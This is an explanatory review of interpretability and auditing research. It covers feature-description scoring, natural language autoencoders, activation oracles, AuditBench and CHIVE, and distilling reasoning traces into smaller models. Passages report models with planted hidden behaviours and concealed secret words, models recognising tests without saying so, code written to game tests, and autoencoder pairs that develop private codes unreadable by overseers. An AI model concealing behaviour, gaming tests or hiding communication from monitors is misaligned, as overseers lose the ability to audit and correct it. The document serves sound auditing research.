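4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activations p and the true ones a:

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² ]

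Suppose the description is "bread and other baked goods" and the text is "Fresh bread with butter". The true activations are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 9, 1 and 0. Both lists average 2.5. The top of the fraction is 6.25 + 35.75 + 3.75 + 1.25 = 47, and the two sums of squares are 43 and 57. The score is 47 / √(43 × 57), or about 0.95.

This is another simulatability test, and it tolerates a lot of error. The description misses the neuron's weak response to "butter", but the score is still high because one large activation dominates it. Doubling every prediction would not change the score either, since correlation doesn't depend on scale.

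Even so, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The average score in one layer was 0.147, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes. Even the best-scoring 0.6% of descriptions were often wrong when *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used them to predict when their neurons would be active. The predictions had a precision of 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations did not occur.

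### From neurons to features

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which no short description can cover. Many researchers now describe features instead, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that approximates a list of activations h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d is a feature, and its number f measures how active it is. Training pushes most of these numbers to zero, so only a few features are active at any token. Ideally, a feature corresponds to one concept, such as Spanish text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

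A feature can still be hard to describe precisely. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every activation but also many places where the feature is inactive, while "'stop' after 'don't'" misses the activations after "won't". Simulation scoring tends to favour the broader description.

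### Better scoring methods and their shortcuts

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) popularised *detection* and *fuzzing*, which require simpler judgements from the grader. In detection, the grader reads whole passages and picks out those that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the grader reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

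Newer methods add near misses. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. For the "stop" feature, "please stop" would be a good near miss. The method also checks a second description, of which words become more likely when the feature is changed inside the model. Bills and colleagues' method covered only what activates a neuron, not what it does once active.

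Other researchers have an agent revise the description after each test. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent write 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 matched controls, then score the description on seven measures. The agent changed one description from phrases about "technology and troubleshooting" to informal French phrasing in that setting.

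The agent produced up to four revisions of each original description, and a revision came out best for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence that revising helps than it seems, because with four revisions, one of them would come first 80% of the time by chance if all five descriptions were equally good.

Scores also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured how much of the variation came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. With a new random set of example texts, simulation scoring came out at about zero on both models. Detection, the most stable method overall, reached only 0.18 and 0.07 on this test. When the researchers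 reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, simulation and detection stayed above 0.8, but fuzzing fell below 0.3, so a fuzzing score can depend heavily on wording.

A grader may not need the description to score well. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for features. The site cuts its example texts so that the most active token usually falls in the middle. A rule that always predicts activity on the middle token, without using the description, reached an average correlation of 0.732. In fuzzing, a similar rule reached an accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the site had marked, and under a less favourable assumption the rule scored 0.880.

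Chen found no sign that the language models were using this shortcut in the few cases that could reveal it. Like any simulatability score, these scores still need to be compared with scores obtained without the right description. Chen therefore cut the texts at random points and repeated the test with the descriptions shuffled among features. Jev, a commercial model, scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions.

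### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes everything in a language model's activations at a single token of a single text, whereas a feature's description has to fit thousands of texts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build the NLA from two copies of the model they are studying.

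The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the list of activations h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a new list of activations, R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the two lists:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

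FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activation lists. Guessing h̄ every time would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 70% smaller than it would be from guessing h̄.

Training began with summaries of text snippets by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training then continued without Claude's summaries. At each step, the verbalizer described a batch of activations and received more reward the more accurately the reconstructor rebuilt them, while the reconstructor was trained to reduce its error. The finished NLAs reached an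 FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward depends only on reconstruction, not on whether a description is true. Even so, on five tests with known answers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, and on one test the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

The researchers also used other methods to check what the descriptions suggested. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model's line ended with the new rhyme, which suggests that the original description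 reflected a real plan.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

Descriptions can also include things that the model never writes. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts had at least one description suggesting that the model recognised a test. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything suggesting this. Nobody can observe what the model believed, but such descriptions became less common when the researchers made prompts more realistic, as one would expect. NLAs also helped an investigating agent find out why a model misbehaved.

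### Activation oracles

An NLA chooses what to describe. An activation oracle answers a question. To build one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model under study to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". Early in the oracle's processing, the method adds an activation vector v from the other model to the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder:

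h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The fraction keeps the direction of v but removes its length, and ‖h‖ rescales it to match the oracle's own activations. This lets one oracle read vectors from different layers.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle must give the words just before or after the point the activations came from. There is no reconstructor, so the reward is for correct answers.

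Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that give clues to a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks.

A question lets the user ask directly about what they want to know, but it also gives the oracle something to guess from. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of a model that has noticed several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and attribute it to the model. It may also infer the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader could. An NLA isn't given a question, so an unexpected mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?".

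Oracles also invent details. One remedy is to ask several times and keep only answers that agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that requiring at least eight of ten answers to match raised accuracy on a secret-word test from 46.6% to 94.3%. With that requirement, the oracle gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

### Missing and invented details

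During training, only the reconstructor uses the NLA's descriptions. An investigator who reads them later needs them to describe the activation accurately. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, the nickname "Tiny" can identify a man who is two metres tall.

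The reward also gives the verbalizer little reason to mention something that hardly affects the squared error, even if it matters a lot to an investigator. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured such omissions using artificial texts whose details were known exactly. For some details, a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations directly) was right 55% to 72% of the time, while the verbalizers stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

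Invented details are easier to find, because a reader can compare the description with the original text. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such false claims, at about the same rate throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading for repeated themes.

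Dingeto tested how much reconstruction depends on specific claims by changing them one at a time to false alternatives. On a released NLA for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 2% of the specific claims made a clear difference. The true share is probably higher, since the test often missed information that was known to be there. But reconstruction clearly depended mostly on the general subject of the text, since it survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words.

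Denamganaï (2026) reached a similar result in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* by comparing pairs of descriptions. The reconstructor rebuilt activations from each description, and the one whose rebuilt activations came closer to the real ones won. An activation's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. Against a copy of itself with one false claim added or substituted, it won only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 comparisons.

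One weakness of this test is that it assumes the NLA's original description is true. If the original claim was wrong, the judge was choosing between two false claims and had no reason to prefer either. But the judge also had an advantage that a human reader lacks, because it could compare each description with the real activations.

### Private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a code that people do not understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. Denamganaï also found no private code in a rewriting test on a released NLA.

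These tests should catch a code hidden in word order or unusual phrasing, but they can miss one made of false statements. If the pair had come to use "a king" as a signal for texts about war, a French translation of the description would still mention a king, so the signal would survive.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five standard training runs with the artificial texts. The reconstructor depended on certain false statements to rebuild the activations. When Dingeto replaced it with a separately trained one, the share of these coded statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. The artificial texts followed fixed templates, so full-sized NLAs may behave differently. But the paraphrasing results cannot rule out such codes in full-sized NLAs, and a separately trained reconstructor would be a better check.

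The warm start and a penalty on the verbalizer for moving too far from its earlier word choices help keep the text readable. Without the warm start, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The length limit also prevents the verbalizer from simply copying out a long text. The quality of the writing still declined steadily during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a hidden code.

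A better reward is hard to design. Denamganaï proposes rewarding descriptions that rule out false alternatives. Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affected reconstruction, but the verbalizer learned to restructure its sentences, and its individual claims were no better supported.

Dingeto had more success by training the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, so that a probe could check the verbalizer's claims about them. On a small language model, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, up from 82% without the extra training. The method works only for facts the developer chose in advance, so it cannot check a surprising claim about anything else.

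### Oracles with a blind spot

It seems natural to train an oracle on the very model that it will investigate. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make the oracle worse at finding what the model hides. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and compared three kinds of oracle. These are the results for copies that gave helpful clues and had trained only on the secret-word game:

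| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

(Karvonen and colleagues' 21% came from a harder test, in which the models had also trained on a large amount of ordinary conversation.)

The blind spot was specific to the secret word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy tended to miss "leaf" but could still find "moon", and the reverse was true for the "moon" oracle. A probe could still read the secret word from the failing oracle's own activations, so the information was still present. Removing the effects of fine-tuning from some of the oracle's middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answers. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because the word left a trace in all the training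 activations but was never the answer to a training question.

The failing oracles often gave a wrong word with high confidence. Asking the same question ten times might therefore produce the same wrong answer each time, which would pass Bauer and colleagues' filter. The experiment covered one model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that refused to give clues.

An oracle trained on the original model avoids this problem. The same approach has had some success with NLAs. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers trained on four original models named the secret words of fine-tuned copies at 14% to 27% of token positions. But an investigator may not have a copy of the model from before it learned its secret. Planting a known word and checking that the oracle can find it would not show that it can find an unknown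 one, because an oracle that reads "moon" correctly may still miss "leaf".

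## An AI agent investigating another model

Companies audit new language models for unwanted behaviour before releasing them, and AI agents can now do part of this work. The agent talks to the model under investigation (the target), calls tools such as oracles and autoencoders, and reports a conclusion, for example that the target flatters its users. It has to choose what to test next and work out what caused the behaviour, so it needs tool output that suggests a test or supports a causal claim. A reconstructor, by contrast, needs only a text that identifies the activations.

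### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools help an AI agent investigate another model. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked.

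The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged at least one guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues compared conversation alone with conversation plus one of 12 tools. They ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

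The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the model, according to the current version of the paper. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a figure of about 37% in a March 2026 summary. Flattery and self-promotion were easy to find because they appear in ordinary replies. The agent often missed behaviours that need a particular trigger, such as a user who works at Anthropic.

### One call, many examples

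The three most successful tools were new versions of tools that had not helped in their original form. One is text completion, in which the target model continues text that the agent supplies without the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Another has the target write the user's next message, and the third lets the agent choose the opening words of the target's reply.

In the original versions, the agent writes one input and gets one output. In the new versions, the agent can give a short hint about what it is looking for. A second language model then writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, the tool runs the target on all of them, and the agent receives all the input-output pairs.

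| Tool added to conversation | One pair per call | Many pairs per call |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | About 35% | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | About 35% | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply | About 35% | 51.6% |

The agent could have collected the same kind of evidence with the original tools, but it would have had to write the inputs itself and make up to 100 calls. The new versions therefore change the amount of content and who writes the inputs, as well as the format. To isolate the format, researchers would have to show the agent the same 100 pairs one at a time.

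A list makes repetition easy to see. When the target was a model that favours Anthropic researchers, many of the imagined users in the messages it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. The agent took this as a clue and compared the feedback the target gave to people from different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it through conversation alone.

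Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On these, the new text completion tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Other models had learned their behaviour from example conversations. On the half of these that were hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools lowered it.

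### Evidence that the agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. They ran each tool on fixed prompts, gave the output to a language model and asked it for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In a second test, a language model that was told the behaviour judged whether individual outputs pointed to it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's results, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". They suggest three causes.

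Agents underused some tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the original text completion tool, the agent never called it. On behaviours the new version of the tool revealed reliably, agents with the original succeeded in only about 15% of runs. When agents could set the opening words of a reply, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

Noise was another problem. One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model's outputs often described faults it did not have. Agents spent time on these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. Another tool gave the agent 50 summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing program. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. The summaries also directed their attention to some behaviours and away from others. Agents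 with the summaries identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but identified the models with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

Agents did not always form the right hypothesis from relevant evidence. Some target models, when given an impossible programming problem, write code that only produces the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents needed to set an impossible problem and inspect the solution, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. They also made mistakes when the evidence was in plain language. Petri's summaries directly described one model's rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

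Agents did better when the output named a topic they could ask about. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, agents succeeded in one of 16 runs with conversation alone, eight with the autoencoder's features on AI governance, and 14 with an activation oracle. But they succeeded in 15 with the new text completion tool, which had no access to activations.

The format of the activation tools may also have held agents back. The oracle and autoencoder each returned a report on the same 50 prompts. The researchers had filtered these reports because the raw output was too long and noisy. Agents could not choose other prompts, so they could not use these tools to test ideas they got from the reports.

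Some failures may come from the target models, since an agent cannot find a behaviour that a model hardly shows. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, but this is a weaker requirement. The choice of agent may matter too. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that how a tool is packaged may matter less for more capable agents.

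### CHIVE: finding causes by editing prompts

An AuditBench agent has to find out what is unusual about a model. Once someone has noticed an odd response, the task is to find out why it occurred. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to study explanations of this kind. It looks for odd behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, a user had asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

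```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. In fact, Math.random() gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. CHIVE investigated the mistake in four steps:

1. It ran Gemma on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collected 30 responses to each.
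2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, flagged unexpected behaviour and wrote a fixed yes-or-no question for detecting it. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of its 30 responses.
3. An agent edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and counted the mistakes again. It usually ran 10 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour.
4. A judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

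When the agent renamed max and min to a and b, only one response in 30 contained the mistake. Other neutral names also suppressed the mistake, but "upper" and "lower" brought it back. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues write claims from the measured results rather than rely on the agent's written explanation, which may be incomplete. Each claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. Renaming the inputs changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from ideas the investigating agent thought worth testing.

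### Reading the transcript works as well

A second agent, the predictor, judges these claims without running any experiments. It sees the conversation, the behaviour's definition and original rate, and a description of the edit, then gives the probability that the claim is true. This is a simulatability test with an agent as the reader. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to one tool. With an oracle, the predictor asks a question about a chosen part of the conversation. With an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, it chooses up to 32 tokens per call. For each token, the NLA returns a description, and the sparse autoencoder returns a list of 15 active features.

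The table gives AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
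| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them clearly hurt Gemini. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target.

Underuse of the tools, one of the causes in AuditBench, does not explain this. Raising the limit to ten calls did not help, and neither did giving the predictor the NLA's descriptions of every token in short conversations. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

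### The missing causal link

The predictors made some use of the tools. In the randomNum case, Karvonen and colleagues report that the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor work out that the names had caused Gemma's mistake. But that cause is not in the description itself, and anyone reading the transcript can already see both the names and the wrong range.

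The NLA's output usually described the part of the prompt that the edit would change, and usually described the behaviour, but it rarely stated that one caused the other. A language model judge found such a statement for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%), and for only 1.2% when it read the descriptions of every token.

Weaker hints were common but added little. The judge found at least one for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. A prediction based only on how often the hints appeared scored 0.60, while one based on the transcript scored 0.77 on the same claims. Adding the hints to the transcript-based prediction raised its score by 0.001.

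Accurate-sounding descriptions can also suggest the wrong cause. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. But xqc is also a well-known streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor therefore attributed the choice to fame and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

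When a description did not mention a cause, predictors tended to conclude that there was none. With the NLA, Claude's accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. Its overall accuracy changed little, but it became more inclined to answer that an edit would have no effect.

Establishing a cause requires comparing what happens with and without it. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested, but did not prove, that the model first identifies the state. The researchers then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". CHIVE's predictors could not make such changes, because the result would nearly have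 given them the answer.

It is not clear whether better tools could find the causal link in activations alone. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used an NLA's description to decide whether the mark had caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing gave the NLA activations from more layers and earlier tokens, and rewarded it for true claims. These changes improved results on most of their other tests but not on this one. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, or the training may not reward the NLA for reporting it.

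### Does this carry over to real audits?

Karvonen and colleagues describe their test as a proxy. In CHIVE, anyone can settle a claim by editing the prompt and running the model again, so nobody needs a tool to predict the result. Auditors use activation tools mostly where no such check exists. The tools could therefore be useful in real audits despite these results, but auditors cannot tell how often the tools are right.

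The behaviours in real audits are also more complex. CHIVE mostly found coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, whereas an audit might investigate a model that writes code to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may represent such behaviour more distinctly. This is possible, but they give no evidence for it, and they acknowledge that failure on simple cases is not encouraging for harder ones.

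A more convincing difference is that auditors often want to know what a model represented, not what caused its behaviour. If an NLA's descriptions suggest that a model regarded its cleanup code as hiding misbehaviour, this is worth knowing even if nobody can show that the thought caused the action. But many such findings imply a causal claim. If a model bypassed its permissions and the descriptions suggest that it considered this legitimate, the finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. CHIVE's results apply to this causal claim.

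The choice of behaviours may also favour the transcript over tools that read activations. CHIVE's investigator generates possible causes by reading the prompt, and the filters keep those that a clean edit can isolate. The test is therefore unlikely to include causes that no reader would suspect, even though those are the cases where reading activations could add most.

Supporters of these tools argue that the tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses. To examine this, Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from the original NLA paper, including one in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every case, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions,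 and they tested only four cases, all already solved. An auditor would also have to choose among the guesses.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They also recommend that audit reports state which findings a reader could get from the transcript and which only the tool revealed. AuditBench and CHIVE made this distinction possible by including an agent without the tools.

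### When tools helped agents

Several other experiments in 2026 found that agents benefited from tool output, including some in which the conversation did not contain the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a model with planted misalignment. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with other methods, even without seeing the training data. A planted behaviour can leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an agent can look for anything that seems out of place. In the randomNum case, the misleading names were part of the prompt, so nothing was out of place.

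Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, made such traces easier to find by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. For each possible next token v after a text x, they calculated

Δᵥ(x) = (fine-tuned model's score for v) − (original model's score for v)

They did this at many points in ordinary web text and recorded the tokens with the largest increases at each point. They then made a short list of the tokens recorded most often, ranked by frequency. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes might favour "cake" even in unrelated texts.

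An agent that received the list identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than one that could only question the two models. It also did better than an agent using an earlier method that compares activations, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as text on the subject. The list needs little interpretation because it combines evidence from many texts and the agent only has to name a common theme.

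Another kind of tool lets the agent check its own reading of an activation. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave an agent a searchable database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text around it. The agent looks up the activations most similar to the one under study, reads their texts and guesses a shared concept. It then builds a direction u for that concept, with length 1, and subtracts it from the activation a:

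a′ = a − (a · u)u

Finally, the agent searches again with a′. If its guess was right, texts about that concept should disappear from the results, and the agent can look for the next concept.

This agent found more of the main concepts in a passage than an oracle or a sparse autoencoder did. On models that conceal a secret word, it scored 73%, compared with 80% for the oracle and 51% for the autoencoder. The agent could not see the original text in any of these tasks, and it was not compared with an agent that read it. The results therefore show which tool describes activations best, but not whether any of them reveals more than a transcript does.

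A description's value also depends on how capable its reader is. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less room for a description to help. All the predictors in CHIVE were strong models reading the output of weaker ones.

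Other tools give agents causal information. An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to others and to the output. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues had agents follow the connections in such graphs to answer questions such as whether a prediction relied on irrelevant features. On three tasks, the agents matched or beat specialised methods that did not use the graph. CHIVE did not include such a tool.

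Agents can also run the causal tests themselves. In activation patching, the agent replaces the output of one part of a model with the output that part gave for a different prompt, then measures how the model's answer changes (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), agents used this and similar methods on 84 small models that perform tasks such as counting and sorting. The agent observed each component's activity, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal. If the proposal failed, the agent tried another.

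The best agent chose the correct role out of five for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Another agent correctly described the overall task of 83% of the models. Detailed descriptions of components were less reliable, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger agents usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but had trouble testing them, partly because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These agents had an easier search than those in AuditBench because the researchers told them which components to examine.

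## A smaller model trained on another model's reasoning

Training a model on an explanation changes its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce that text. The explanation serves as a pattern for the model to copy, whereas an auditing agent reads a description to decide what to test next.

Many recent language models write a reasoning trace, a passage of intermediate steps, before their final answer. Developers use these traces to improve smaller and cheaper models through distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model:

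1. Give the teacher many questions, and record its traces and answers.
2. Discard the examples with wrong answers, if the right ones are known.
3. Train the student to predict each trace and answer, one token at a time, from the question and the tokens so far.
4. Give the student new questions. It now writes its own trace before each answer.

Step 3 minimises the average of −log p over every token, where p is the probability the student assigned to the token that came next. If a trace has 195 tokens and its answer has five, the trace supplies 97.5% of the terms in the average. The calculation does not measure whether the trace is true, faithful or readable.

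### Correct traces and wrong ones

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether student models learn better from true traces than from false ones. It used CoTemp QA, a set of questions about facts that overlap in time. One question lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where, according to the list, he worked from 1964 to 1975.

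These questions have such a regular structure that a program can write a correct trace for each one. The trace names the relation in time (here "during") and quotes the fact that settles the question. The researchers also made wrong traces, which name the wrong relation and quote an irrelevant fact but still end in the right answer. They repeated the experiment on MARCO, which contains real search queries, and bAbI, which contains short artificial reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers:

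| Questions | Student | Trained on answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

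Students trained on wrong traces did better than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, once by 11 points. Correct traces gave better results in the other four, including the only one with a larger student, by about 3 to 8 points. In five of the seven, students did better with no traces than with correct ones.

Students trained on wrong traces often wrote a wrong trace and then a right answer. On the Hasratyan question, Llama-3.2-1B named the wrong relation, quoted a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in 1959, and answered "History Museum of Armenia". A person who read that trace would learn nothing about how the student found the museum. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the student learns the layout of the traces, which is the same in both versions, but not their meaning.

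They also tested whether correct traces and correct answers tended to occur together in these students. The test statistics were 0.34 and 2.93, both below the 3.84 needed for significance, and the researchers concluded that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a link, and 2.93 is not far below the threshold.

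Each of these questions comes with a passage that contains the answer or the facts behind it, so a student can learn to find the answer without spelling out the steps. The researchers limit their findings to this kind of question and to models of the sizes they used. They point out that in mathematics and programming, generating a checkable trace for every problem is often impossible.

### Good for training, hard to read

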